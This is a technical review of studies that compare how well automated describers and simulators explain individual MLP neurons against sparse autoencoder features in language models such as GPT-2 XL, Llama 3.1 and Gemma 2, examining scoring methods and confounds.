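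They then applied the method of Bricken and colleagues, with Claude 3 Opus as both describer and scorer. On average, 100 random features scored significantly higher than 100 random neurons. In another test, Opus rated how well the text that activates a unit matches the unit's description, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. Features again scored higher, this time against neurons from the preceding layer.

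These ratings measure specificity (whether the described subject is present when the unit is active) but not sensitivity (whether the unit is active when the subject is present). A feature that fired on only a tenth of all references to the Golden Gate Bridge could still get a 3 every time. Templeton and colleagues say they had no unbiased way to generate text for a sensitivity test. *Automating Interpretability with Agents* cites Tian and colleagues' finding that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity. Neurons may have the same weakness, so it is unclear how such a test would change the gap between features and neurons.

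The larger difficulty is that a neuron is one step in a layer's computation, while a feature of the residual stream describes the combined output of many neurons and the attention layers. Suppose ten neurons each respond to a different mixture of subjects, and all ten mixtures include bridges. Their outputs could add up to a clear signal for bridges in the residual stream. A feature that tracks this signal would be easy to describe, even though none of the neurons is.

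This is an advantage for someone who wants to know what the model represents at that point. It is less useful for learning how an MLP layer produced the signal, because the feature does not correspond to any step in that layer. A transcoder, or a dictionary trained on the layer's own activations like that of Bricken and colleagues, is a closer match for neurons.

Units taken from different locations can also differ in depth. OpenAI found that neuron scores fell with depth in GPT-2 XL, and the advantage of features fell with depth in Pythia-70M. If random neurons come from all over the model and features only from a layer chosen because it looked promising, part of the difference in scores may be due to the layer. Taking the neurons from the layer just before the features, as in the specificity test, removes most of this problem, but the neurons still belong to a single step of the model's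 computation, while the features describe the combined result of several steps.

The comparisons may also be unequal in how they handle negative activations. Residual-stream coordinates can be negative, and Cunningham and colleagues set their negative values to zero before scoring. This probably did not lower the scores, since one side of a coordinate should be easier to describe than both, but it leaves the negative side undescribed. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the effect depends on whether the MLPs are gated, and Anthropic has not published the model's design. The scoring method came from work on a model with ReLU neurons, whose activations run from zero to a maximum. If Sonnet's neurons are gated and the method was unchanged, the test ignored their negative activations.

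### The effect of sparse activity

In the random examples that Bricken and colleagues used, 88% of feature activations were zero, compared with 54% of neuron activations. Even 88% is low for features that they say are typically active on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so the examples may not have been a plain random sample. The difference in zeros between features and neurons affects scores in several ways, not all of which favour features.

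With Pythia, for instance, a "random" fragment had to contain some variation in the unit's activity. A coordinate that is always active varies in nearly every fragment, while a feature that is active on one token in 10,000 varies in at most about 0.6% of 64-token fragments. The feature's random fragments therefore tend to resemble its top fragments, which makes the two harder for the simulator to distinguish.

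Bricken and colleagues selected most of their test fragments based on what activates the unit, which exaggerates how often a feature fires. As a check, they reweighted the tokens to reflect how common each level of activation is in ordinary text. Many features then scored close to zero, while the scores of neurons changed less. They do not think this is the better measure, because features fire so rarely that nearly all the weight falls on text where the feature is inactive. A description's score then rises very little for correctly identifying what activates the feature and drops sharply for a single false positive. This defence is reasonable, but it means that the size of the gap between features and neurons depends on how much activating text the test includes.

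Spacing the activation levels evenly between zero and the maximum also overrepresents strong activations, because most activations are weak. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to this way of presenting features and recommends deciles, each holding a tenth of the activations. Weak activations also fit the descriptions less well. When the Arabic feature is barely active, only 25% of the tokens are in Arabic script, compared with 98% when its activation is above 5. However, the same spacing is used for neurons, so it does not obviously favour features.

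A more basic objection is that neurons might do just as well as features if they had the same threshold. The encoder of an autoencoder normally subtracts a constant before the ReLU, which removes weak and noisy activity. *AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* tested this objection by adding a similar threshold to the MLP neurons of layer 1, which raised their scores slightly at most. Features without a threshold still beat the neurons on top-and-random text, although the features' descriptions became nearly useless for predicting activity in random fragments.

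Cunningham and colleagues tried a stricter version on PCA and ICA, keeping only the K most active directions for each token, with K equal to the average number of active features. This restriction accounted for only a small part of the gap. They did not report the same test for neurons. EleutherAI later ran it under the name "top-k neurons".

Sparsity alone may also not be enough to make a unit easy to describe. Among the Pythia features, a feature's score had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the skew of its activations, which is high when the feature is usually near zero and occasionally large. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. The neurons were still polysemantic, and a small calculation shows why.

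Take a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally likely contexts, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on only in context A, the model predicts that token perfectly and must guess among three in the other contexts. Its average loss is

¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron is on in both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is

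ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The neuron with two meanings gives better predictions, so training will favour it. But OpenAI got higher neuron scores with a sparse activation function, which suggests sparsity can help without removing the problem.

### Missing features and one description per unit

A model's MLP layer has a fixed set of neurons, but researchers who train a dictionary often leave out some of its features. Bricken and colleagues excluded 168 dead features and another 292 that were active on less than one token in a million. Excluding the dead features does no harm, since they contribute nothing. The other 292 do fire occasionally, and Bricken and colleagues found almost no interpretable features in groups of this kind. But these 292 make up only about 7% of the live features, so even if they had all scored zero, including them would have lowered the average score by only about 7%, which is too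 little to explain the difference from neurons.

The same rule could matter much more for other dictionaries. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whose replication appears alongside the paper, found that more than half the features in his one-layer dictionary activated very rarely. In Claude 3 Sonnet, about 2% of features were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest.

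A bigger asymmetry is that no dictionary reproduces a layer's activations exactly, whereas the layer's neurons make up its activations in full. Bricken and colleagues' 4,096 features recover 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP layer provides. Templeton and colleagues report that their dictionaries explain at least 65% of the variance. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 25 to 40. The feature scores cover only what the dictionary captured, and the rest may well be harder to describe.

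Finally, the describer had to produce one short description for each unit. Bricken and colleagues told Claude to be succinct and not to list specific tokens. One of their neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. That list is short and informative, but a model asked for a single brief interpretation is unlikely to give it.

The human ratings suggest that this is only part of the problem. A description that lists four subjects could lose all 3 points for specificity and still earn 11. The median neuron scored 0, so Jermyn usually could not find even a list. A more capable describer, or a person with more time for each neuron, might have found patterns he missed.

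Writing one description per unit also gives features more words in total. After the exclusions, the dictionary has 3,636 features for 512 neurons, or about seven per neuron. The number of features does not seem to explain the scores by itself, since Cunningham and colleagues got similar scores from dictionaries with fewer features than the residual stream has coordinates, though those dictionaries reconstructed the activations less accurately. A more even test, which none of the three studies tried, would give both sets of descriptions the same total length and compare how much of the whole layer's activity each set predicts.

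## A trained describer for neurons (Transluce, 2024)

In the early comparisons, general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and Claude wrote the descriptions, and neurons mostly scored lower than sparse features. A model trained to write descriptions might have described the neurons better. In October 2024, Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, released descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They had trained one model to write descriptions and another to score them. On a sample of 100 neurons, the descriptions scored 0.61 on average, about four times the 0.15 that OpenAI reported for GPT-2 XL. But Choi and colleagues changed almost every part of the pipeline at once, and they did not score any SAE features.

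### Exemplars and prompts

Choi and colleagues took exemplars from both chats and web pages, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on web text before it became a chat model. The chats came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million real conversations with language models, and the web pages were 10 billion tokens from FineWeb. Each excerpt was up to 95 tokens long and began with the same 30-token opening of a Llama chat. They added this opening to the web text too, so that the model would treat the text as a user's message. They divided the corpus into three equal parts: one for finding exemplars, a validation set for choosing between descriptions, and a test set.

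Each neuron has two sets of exemplars, one with its highest activations and one with its lowest, to cover both polarities. The describer receives one set at a time, producing 917,504 descriptions for the whole model.

A prompt contains 10 to 20 exemplars as running text, with double curly brackets around the most active tokens. The activation cut-off for brackets adjusts so that every prompt has at least three bracketed tokens. A token just above the cut-off looks the same as one at the neuron's maximum. OpenAI's layout lists each token with its activation value beside it, which keeps the values but breaks up the text. Choi and colleagues suspected that this makes the text harder for a model to use.

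Transluce compared the two layouts with GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, as the describer. Highlighting scored higher on 2,000 neurons with the fine-tuned simulator. That simulator had been trained on descriptions of highlighted text, so Transluce repeated the test on 100 neurons with an ordinary prompted simulator, and highlighting scored higher again.

Two common prompting techniques lowered the descriptions' scores: giving the describer several worked examples instead of one, and asking it to reason step by step. Choi and colleagues think both reduce the variety among drafts, which matters when only the best of many is kept. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain why extra examples also lower scores when there is only one draft.

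These preferences may not carry over to features. According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), Puri and colleagues ran a broader set of prompt tests on SAE features and sometimes got the opposite result, especially on how to present the activations. The two groups scored descriptions differently, which could fully explain the disagreement. But if neurons and features need different layouts, a comparison that uses one prompt for both will favour whichever kind of unit the researchers used to tune the prompt.

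### A simulator trained on imperfect descriptions

Choi and colleagues wanted to score 25 drafts for each side of each neuron, using 25 excerpts per draft, or about 573 million excerpts in total. A prompted simulator was too slow because it has to be a large model and needs a long prompt. So they fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to read a description and an excerpt and predict a whole number from 0 to 10 at every token.

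To learn this, the simulator needs examples of accurate descriptions together with real activations. But finding accurate descriptions without human labour requires a simulator. Choi and colleagues got around this in two stages:

1. They took about 2,100 neurons and paired each excerpt with a randomly chosen draft from GPT-4o-mini, good or bad. This gave 105,450 training examples for a first simulator.
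2. They took 2,000 new neurons, used the first simulator to rank the drafts, and trained a second simulator on only the best draft for each side.

The second simulator chose the descriptions for the released database and produced most of the published scores.

The simulator also shares its origin with the subject model, so before fine-tuning its layers contained the neurons whose activity it would have to predict. It receives only the description, not the neuron's identity, but a copy of Llama may still reproduce Llama's notion of, say, technical language more easily than an unrelated model or a person would. The only other simulator in the study, a prompted Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, belongs to the same family.

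### Best-of-k selection and distillation

Best-of-k selection means generating k drafts for a unit and keeping the one with the highest simulation score. To make the drafts differ, Choi and colleagues varied the number of exemplars and the worked example across prompts. They generated 50 drafts with GPT-4o-mini for each side of 2,000 neurons, then fine-tuned it to produce the winning draft directly from the exemplars. This step, called distillation, is meant to give the describer's first attempt some of the quality that previously took many attempts.

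For the database, Transluce generated 25 drafts per side with the distilled GPT-4o-mini and again kept the best. They then used the results for 8,000 neurons to fine-tune another copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a describer. It scored slightly higher than the distilled GPT-4o-mini, but the database uses GPT-4o-mini's descriptions because they were quicker to obtain. Transluce has published the weights of the Llama describer and the simulator.

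The average score of the best draft follows a power law that levels off, which one can write as

s(k) = s∞ − b · k⁻ᶜ

where s∞ is the score that the curve approaches as k grows, and b and c are positive constants. Choi and colleagues fitted the curve to values of k up to 25, and it correctly predicted the averages for 26 to 50 drafts. Most of the gain comes from the first few drafts. The original GPT-4o-mini would need about 150 drafts to match what the distilled version achieves with 50.

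Distillation also raised the fitted ceiling s∞, so the ceiling depends on the describer as well as the neurons, and we can't treat it as the limit of what short descriptions can do. The second distillation, into Llama, raised scores much less than the first. The method may have been close to its limit, though the simulator or the exemplars could be what limited it.

The whole database cost $15,951 for GPT-4o-mini and $5,174 for 2,891 hours of GPU time, or about 4.6 cents per neuron. GPT-4o-mini produced 595 million tokens of output, or about 26 tokens per draft, which is enough to name a few different subjects but not to list a dozen.

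### The same descriptions under two simulators

Choi and colleagues compared the describer's descriptions with human ones. Four people wrote trial descriptions, and the one who scored consistently higher, a co-author, went on to describe 100 random neurons, one side of each. This person saw the same pool of exemplars as the describer and could revise a description after seeing its score on the validation set. This took about 3.6 minutes and three drafts per neuron. For both the human and the describer, the draft with the best validation score was evaluated on the test set.

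| Source of the description | Fine-tuned 8B simulator | Prompted 70B simulator | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained describer | 0.61 | 0.38 | −0.23 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.34 | −0.21 |
| Difference | 0.06 | 0.04 | |

Changing the simulator shifted the average score by more than 0.2, while changing the source of the descriptions shifted it by about 0.05. The automatic descriptions account for about 37% of the variance in activity with one simulator and 14% with the other.

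The automatic descriptions score slightly higher than the human ones under both simulators. Comparing human descriptions scored with the fine-tuned simulator (0.55) to automatic descriptions scored with the prompted one (0.38) would reverse that ranking.

The machine's lead over the human is probably real, but it is small. Its descriptions scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons with the fine-tuned simulator and for 65 with the prompted one. Some of the lead may come from extra attempts, since the machine had 25 drafts to choose from and the human had about three. Small differences in wording can also change a score by more than the average gap between the machine and the human. For a neuron that responds to reinforcement learning, both wrote that it detects terms from that field and added a few examples, but the machine's description scored 0.83 and the human's 0.74.

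Neurons that were easy for the machine to describe also tended to be easy for the human, under both simulators. So the scores reflect something about the neurons, even though their overall level depends heavily on the simulator.

Scores across the whole model support this. In OpenAI's results for GPT-2 XL, the most common scores in a layer are mostly close to zero, whereas in Llama they are around 0.5 or higher. Llama's average score falls from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rises again, while GPT-2 XL's declines with depth. In layers 14 to 18 and 30 to 31 of Llama, the scores have two peaks. One group of neurons has good descriptions, while the other scored much lower even with the best of 25 drafts. The second group may respond to mixtures that don't fit in a short description, or to patterns that this describer can't recognise.

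### Why the score is higher than OpenAI's

Choi and colleagues report in a footnote that their scores were higher than OpenAI's average of 0.151, even when they used OpenAI's layout of tokens and activations. They say that many differences between the set-ups could contribute to the gap, including the subject model and the source of the exemplars.

| | OpenAI | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
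| Subject model | GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 8 billion |
| MLP neurons | Plain | Gated |
| Polarity | Positive side only | Both sides, described separately |
| Text | 60,000 excerpts from GPT-2's training data | A million chats and 10 billion tokens of web pages |
| Excerpt length | 64 tokens | Up to 95 tokens, with a fixed 30-token opening |
| Exemplars per prompt | 5 | 10 to 20 |
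| Layout | Each token beside its activation | Active tokens highlighted |
| Describer | GPT-4, prompted | GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned |
| Selection | One description, revised in some experiments | Best of 25 drafts |
| Simulator | GPT-4, prompted | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned |
| Test text | 5 top and 5 random excerpts | 20 top and 5 random excerpts |

No experiment changed these one at a time, but we can make a rough guess at what mattered from the published scores. Replacing the fine-tuned simulator with a prompted one lowers the score from 0.61 to 0.38, which is half of the 0.46 difference between 0.61 and 0.15. This split is approximate because the prompted simulator was a Llama model, not GPT-4.

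The human scores help explain the other half of the improvement. OpenAI's contractors averaged 0.18 on GPT-2 XL, and the human expert averaged 0.34 on Llama with a prompted simulator. People wrote both sets of descriptions, and neither simulator was trained for the task. Most of the remaining improvement therefore doesn't require a trained describer. Some of it may be due to the expert's skill and chance to revise, and the rest to the neurons, the exemplars and the test text.

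Atkinson and Feucht report that scores in OpenAI's experiments fell as the subject model grew, so Llama's size, about five times that of GPT-2 XL, should have lowered its scores. But its gated neurons may be easier to describe. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that gating may let an MLP hold more features without its activity becoming less sparse. Describing the two sides separately probably helps too, because each description has less to cover.

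A larger corpus also makes the top excerpts more extreme. The top 20 excerpts from hundreds of thousands or more are likely to resemble each other more closely than the top five from 60,000, which makes them easier to summarise. The test excerpts come from the same narrow range of activations.

The change in test text probably had the opposite effect. For a simulator that only separates top excerpts from random ones, the score depends on the mixture:

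r = √(p(1 − p)) · (m₁ − m₀) / σ

where p is the share of tokens in top excerpts, and m₁, m₀ and σ are the two averages and the standard deviation, as before. The square root is 0.5 for OpenAI's even mixture and 0.4 for a mixture with 80% top excerpts. For a unit that reaches 10 on one token in ten of its top excerpts and is otherwise silent, the score falls from 0.23 to 0.15. The mixture used for Llama therefore gives less credit for separating the two kinds of excerpt, and leaves more of the score to depend on picking out the right tokens.

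The fixed 30-token opening could also raise scores. If those tokens count toward the correlation, nearly a third of the scored text is the same in every full-length excerpt. A fine-tuned simulator can learn how neurons usually behave on those tokens without using the description, while a prompted simulator has no such training.

### Choosing and grading with the same simulator

When one simulator both chooses among 25 drafts and grades the winner, the grade may be too high, partly because of luck. If all 25 drafts were equally good and their validation scores differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest score would be about 0.10 too high on average. Choi and colleagues measured this effect by rescoring the chosen descriptions of 100 neurons on the test set. The two sets of scores were highly correlated and differed by 0.04 on average.

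Transluce concludes that overfitting to the validation text is not a major problem at k = 25, though it may raise some scores slightly. This seems right. The 0.61 and 0.55 are test scores, so they already correct for this overfitting. The averages by layer and the best-of-k curves are validation scores, because testing the whole database would have taken another 116 hours of GPU time.

The other possible problem is that the descriptions suit this particular simulator. The simulator learned from GPT-4o-mini's drafts, then selected the drafts used to train the distilled describer. It also selected among the new describer's drafts and scored the result. If it happens to predict more accurately from descriptions that end with a list of quoted words, each step will favour such lists, whether or not they help a person. Testing on new text wouldn't reveal this, because the same simulator does the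 scoring there and the scores would be just as high.

Choi and colleagues recognise this risk, and their main check is the prompted 70B simulator, which wasn't used in training. With that simulator, the automatic descriptions still scored higher than the human ones, 0.38 to 0.34, so their quality doesn't depend entirely on one simulator. However, the human expert had also revised descriptions to raise their scores with the fine-tuned simulator, so both sets may be adapted to it. Choi and colleagues suggest training future simulators on the activations people predict after reading a description. That would test more directly whether the descriptions are useful to human readers.

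The simulator also learned only from neurons, including how their activity typically spreads over an excerpt. SAE features are inactive on most tokens, and their descriptions may use different wording. Applying this simulator unchanged to both would therefore favor neurons, even though the scorer is the same.

### The claim that neurons reach the level of features

It is hard to find anyone who says exactly that neurons are as easy to describe as features given a strong enough describer, though the high scores might suggest it. Choi and colleagues claim that their descriptions match those of a human expert, and that neuron descriptions are useful "without the computational overhead of training SAEs". Their co-author Steinhardt, in the December 2024 talk *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, calls the descriptions "at or slightly above human quality". Both comparisons with humans are between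 two describers of the same neurons.

The word "feature" may add to the confusion. Choi and colleagues use it for any number computed from a model's activations, and their experiments use only neurons. In its launch letter, Transluce advertises "state-of-the-art feature descriptions for neuron activation patterns", which a reader could take to mean descriptions of SAE features.

The researcher Aryaman Arora gives the argument behind the claim more clearly in posts from December 2024, which the notes page *ai preds* reproduces. Arora points out that a description can simply say "concept X and concept Y", so a neuron with two meanings needs a longer description but no dictionary to separate them. Arora argues that with enough computing power to search among such descriptions, researchers can explain neurons far better than before and avoid the question of whether each unit has a single meaning.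 But Arora also expects better automatic descriptions to help SAEs, and does not say that neurons have caught up. In 2026, Arora and colleagues wrote that neurons tend to be "less interpretable" than dictionary features. They also wrote that how much SAEs improve circuit analysis is "unknown", because recent studies had not included neurons as a baseline.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) come closest to reporting parity between neurons and sparse features. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, they find the top activations of neurons "similarly interpretable to transcoder feature activations". Their test uses no written descriptions, so better describers can't explain this result, and neurons are less interpretable than transcoder features when the test includes weaker activations.

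A better describer narrows the gap only if it raises neurons' scores more than features' scores. There are reasons to expect this, since neurons start lower and have more room to improve, and 26 tokens are enough to name two or three subjects. But features also have bad descriptions, like the one Puri and colleagues found for "under someone's belt", and a trained describer should fix some of those. A study that measures only neurons can't show which gain is larger.

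Choi and colleagues say that their pipeline would also work for SAE features, and Transluce later released a simulator for scoring feature descriptions. A direct test would compare neurons with SAE features from the same MLP layers of Llama, using the same number of draft descriptions for each. It would also need a simulator trained on both kinds of unit or on neither.

The study shows that low scores like OpenAI's are not a fixed property of neurons. Human descriptions of Llama's neurons averaged 0.34 even with a prompted simulator and no trained describer. Many neurons in a modern gated model have short descriptions that predict their strongest activity fairly well, and a small model can write these descriptions as well as a careful expert can.

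The scores mainly measure how well the descriptions fit strong activations. Choi and colleagues took the exemplars and most of the test text from each neuron's strongest activations, and they say that the scores do not represent its full behaviour. In Monitor, an interface that uses the descriptions to investigate the model, they noticed that "bible" neurons were active on text unrelated to the Bible. Some of the behaviour they wanted to explain also depended on activations below the top range. Dictionary features might keep their advantage over neurons at these weaker activations. Paulo and colleagues, who scored neurons and features together, found the features "much more interpretable", even after making the neurons equally sparse.

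## One pipeline for both, with features ahead (EleutherAI, 2024–2025)

Transluce trained a describer for neurons but did not try it on features. Paulo and colleagues, most of them at EleutherAI, used one pipeline for both (released in 2024, presented at ICML in 2025). Llama 3.1 70B, prompted but not specially trained, wrote and scored the descriptions. Features scored well above neurons in both subject models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, although a later study that also used a single pipeline found nearly equal scores.

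The describer normally received 40 exemplars per unit, each 32 tokens long, from a 10-million-token sample of web text. As in Transluce's pipeline, the exemplars were running text with the active tokens marked, but the prompt also listed each marked token's activation strength after the exemplar.

### Detection and fuzzing

Instead of asking a simulator for a value at every token, Paulo and colleagues mainly used two yes-or-no tests. For detection, they collected 100 passages in which the unit is active and 100 in which it is not. The active passages included ten from each tenth of the unit's activations, so weak activity counted as much as strong. The scorer received the description and five shuffled passages at a time, and answered 1 or 0 for each. If the description is about the "tight end" position in American football, the scorer should answer 1 for a passage about the tight end Rob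 Gronkowski and 0 for one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. With equal numbers of active and inactive passages, the score is

½ × (share of active passages accepted + share of inactive passages rejected)

Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and so does accepting everything.

In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages that all activate the unit, each with some tokens marked, and must decide which passages have the right tokens marked. Some passages have marks on the tokens that activated the unit, and others have marks on random tokens that did not. For the football description, marks around "tight end" are right and marks around "about" are wrong. In the version that EleutherAI released in July 2024, each tenth of the activations supplied seven passages, five marked correctly and two incorrectly. Fuzzing can expose a description that passes detection for the wrong reason, such as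 one that names the general subject of the passages when the unit responds to a particular word.

The argument for yes-or-no questions depends on sparsity. A feature is zero on nearly all tokens, so most of its variance comes from whether it is active and much less from how strongly. A predictor that outputs the feature's average active value when it predicts activity, and zero otherwise, would capture most of the variance. The argument is weaker for raw neurons, which are rarely exactly zero and vary by degrees.

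Cost was the other reason. Simulating five examples took about 24,000 prompt tokens and 1,600 output tokens, compared with 778 and 12 for detection or fuzzing. At July 2024 prices, EleutherAI estimated that scoring a million features on five examples each with GPT-4o-mini would cost $4,700 by simulation and $125 by either new method. The saving makes it affordable to test each unit on 200 passages from its whole range of activity, instead of a few that activate it most strongly.

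Fuzzing and detection, which take less compute than simulation, only partly match its ranking of descriptions. Across 600 feature descriptions, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation with simulation scores of 0.70 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection. They expected fuzzing to be closer because, like simulation, it tests individual tokens, whereas a scorer can do well in detection without knowing which token the unit responds to.

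Both tests can give overly broad descriptions high scores. Most features are active on less than 0.1% of the text, so a random inactive passage usually has nothing to do with the description. The scorer can then reject the passage even if the description is much too general. Paulo and colleagues cite studies in which many descriptions could not distinguish a feature from similar ones. In the July 2024 version, EleutherAI also looked at individual features and found that the fuzzing scorer was very poor at recognising wrongly marked passages.

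Detection and fuzzing scores are no easier to compare across papers than simulation scores. *Group-SAE* (2024), for example, uses both methods with Gemini 2.0 Flash as describer and scorer, and shows the describer ten active and ten random excerpts. Any of these choices could make its scores differ from those of Paulo and colleagues.

### Features against top-k neurons

Detection needs passages in which the unit is inactive, and a raw neuron has almost none. Paulo and colleagues counted a neuron as active on a token only if it was among the k most active neurons there, with k set to 32 or 256. They report that this made neurons easier to describe, but their table of results has no row for neurons without the rule, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The median scores were:

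| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top-32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top-256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 residual-stream features | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 MLP features | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top-32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top-256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |
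| Untrained SAE | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Random description | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The untrained SAE has random directions and the same kind of sparse activity as a trained one, but its latents score barely above chance. Sparsity alone therefore can't explain the trained features' scores. Llama's neurons score no higher than these random directions.

Neuron and feature scores overlap more in Gemma than in Llama. In Gemma, a quarter of the top-32 neurons score at least 0.70 in fuzzing, while a quarter of the features in the larger dictionary score 0.67 or less. In Llama, a quarter of the neurons score at least 0.62, while a quarter of the MLP features score 0.69 or less.

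Limiting neurons to the top 32 makes the number of active units per token similar to that of an SAE, but not necessarily how often each unit is active. An MLP layer of Gemma 2 9B has 14,336 neurons. If the top 32 all come from one layer, the average neuron is active on

32 / 14,336 ≈ 0.22% of tokens

while the average feature in the larger dictionary is active on about 45 / 131,072, or 0.03%. The smaller dictionary is a closer match. On average about 40 of its 16,384 features are active at once, or 0.24%, and it has nearly as many features as the layer has neurons, so neither side has many more descriptions than the other. Its features still score 0.11 higher than the top-32 neurons in both tests.

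The comparison could be biased if Paulo and colleagues left out rare features. Each unit needs 140 active passages, 40 as exemplars and 100 for testing, and about 30% of the features in the larger Gemma dictionary were active no more than 200 times in the whole sample. If all of these were left out and would have scored at chance, the median across all features would be the score now at about the 29th percentile. That score is at least 0.67 in fuzzing and 0.63 in detection, still above the neurons' 0.62 and 0.59.

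Where the features come from matters less here than it might have for Claude 3 Sonnet. Llama's MLP features come from the output of the MLP layers, so they represent the combined output of those layers' neurons without the rest of the residual stream. They score only slightly lower than the residual-stream features, and 0.24 to 0.26 higher than the top-32 neurons. Depth is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gap, because the table doesn't give the neurons' layers or how many neurons were sampled. Gemma's features scored lower in the earliest layers than in the rest.

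### Changing one part at a time

Paulo and colleagues also measured how much the other parts of the pipeline matter, using more than 500 features from the larger Gemma dictionary. The last two rows of this table give the difference between neurons and features for comparison.

| Change | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplars: strongest only → random | 0.73 → 0.76 | 0.72 → 0.74 |
| Exemplars: strongest only → even spread of strengths | 0.73 → 0.77 | 0.72 → 0.74 |
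| Number of exemplars: 10 → 40 | 0.73 → 0.76 | 0.71 → 0.74 |
| Describer: Llama 8B → Llama 70B | 0.70 → 0.76 | 0.70 → 0.74 |
| Describer: Llama 70B → Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 → 0.75 | 0.74 → 0.75 |
| Scorer: Llama 8B → Llama 70B | 0.70 → 0.76 | 0.70 → 0.74 |
| Scorer: Llama 70B → Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 → 0.76 | 0.74 → 0.72 |
| Gemma: top-32 neurons → 131,000 features | 0.62 → 0.76 | 0.59 → 0.74 |
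| Llama: top-32 neurons → MLP features | 0.55 → 0.79 | 0.53 → 0.79 |

The largest effect of changing the describer is 0.06 in fuzzing, which is less than half the gap between neurons and features in Gemma and a quarter of the gap in Llama. Even Gemma features described by the 8B model (0.70) score higher than neurons described by the 70B model (0.62). An ordinary difference in describer quality would therefore not have reversed the result.

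Other choices mattered even less. Using 60 exemplars instead of 40 lowered both scores by 0.01, and so did leaving out the activation strengths. Asking the describer to reason step by step left fuzzing unchanged and lowered detection by 0.01. Human descriptions of 100 features scored 0.75 in fuzzing and 0.74 in detection, about the same as those of the 70B model. But in simulation the human descriptions scored 0.36 and the model's 0.29, so how the two compare depends partly on the scoring method. Claude might have done better with prompts optimised for it, since Paulo and colleagues had first optimised theirs for Llama.

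The effect of the exemplars depends on which activations the test includes. Descriptions based on the strongest activations were better at rejecting inactive passages but missed more of the weakly active ones. Descriptions based on a wider range of activations would not have had an advantage there if the test had used only strong activations, as much of Transluce's did.

These differences between medians are small, but the differences for individual features can be much larger. One Gemma feature responds to buffers, but also to "buff", "buffet" and "Buffy". With only the strongest exemplars, the description mentioned just buffers and scored 0.80 in fuzzing. With random exemplars, it covered more of the other words and scored 0.95. For a feature about food, random exemplars led to a vague description of prepositions and articles that scored 0.57, while the strongest ones led to a description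 of food and leftovers that scored 0.89. The better choice of exemplars thus varies by feature, and the opposing effects partly cancel in the average. Choosing the best of several drafts, as Transluce did, would recover some of these losses.

All of these experiments used features, so they don't show how much a better describer would help neurons. The gain could be more than 0.06 if neurons are harder to describe in ways that a stronger model can handle.

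### Features and "knowledge neurons"

*The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao et al., 2025) reported a larger advantage for features, with a different model, GPT-4o-mini, writing the descriptions. The study examined how Gemma 2 2B and 9B recall facts, using prompts such as "The official language of Republic of Ingushetia is". On average, features from the residual stream after the MLP scored about 0.6, roughly four times as high as neurons. Features from the MLP activations scored about as high as those from the residual stream, so the advantage doesn't depend on taking features from a different place than neurons.

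They scored both kinds of unit with the same small version of OpenAI's procedure. For each unit, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description from the three most activating of 20 factual prompts. It then predicted the unit's activation on six new prompts, three with high activation and three random, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real values. A correlation over six points is very noisy, with a standard deviation of about 1/√5, or 0.45, if the predictions are unrelated to the real values. Averaging over many units removes most of this noise, but the scores still cover only short statements of fact.

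The selection of units was not matched. For a given prompt, Chen and colleagues selected the features whose activation exceeded 30% of the highest feature activation:

f > 0.3 × max(f)

They selected neurons with an existing method for finding "knowledge neurons", which ranks each neuron by its estimated contribution to the probability of the correct answer. The method raises the neuron's activation in steps from a baseline value w′ to its real value w, and adds up the effect on that probability F:

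attribution = (w − w′) × average of ∂F/∂w along the way

Chen and colleagues select features by activation and neurons by attribution, though they describe the two thresholds as similar. The selected features are therefore strongly active on the prompt, while the selected neurons matter for the answer but may not be especially active. Some of these neurons may score low because, like the "reputation" feature in Gemma, they are easier to describe by their output than by their input. This difference in selection probably favours features, but nobody has measured by how much. Selecting both by activation, or both by attribution, would remove it.

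The number of selected units also affects the average. A fact can activate 20 or more neurons but usually activates fewer features, so the neurons' average includes more units of marginal relevance. Chen and colleagues therefore also scored units one at a time in ranked order. The highest-ranked neurons stayed below 0.4, while the highest-ranked features scored about 0.7. The gap is still large, but the ratio is probably closer to two than to four.

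The paper is also inconsistent about which dictionaries it used. The main text refers to Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that use a thresholded activation function called JumpReLU. The list of settings instead describes training with a sigmoid activation, which is never exactly zero, and dictionary sizes based on the number of MLP neurons. This difference in activation function could affect how easy the features are to describe.

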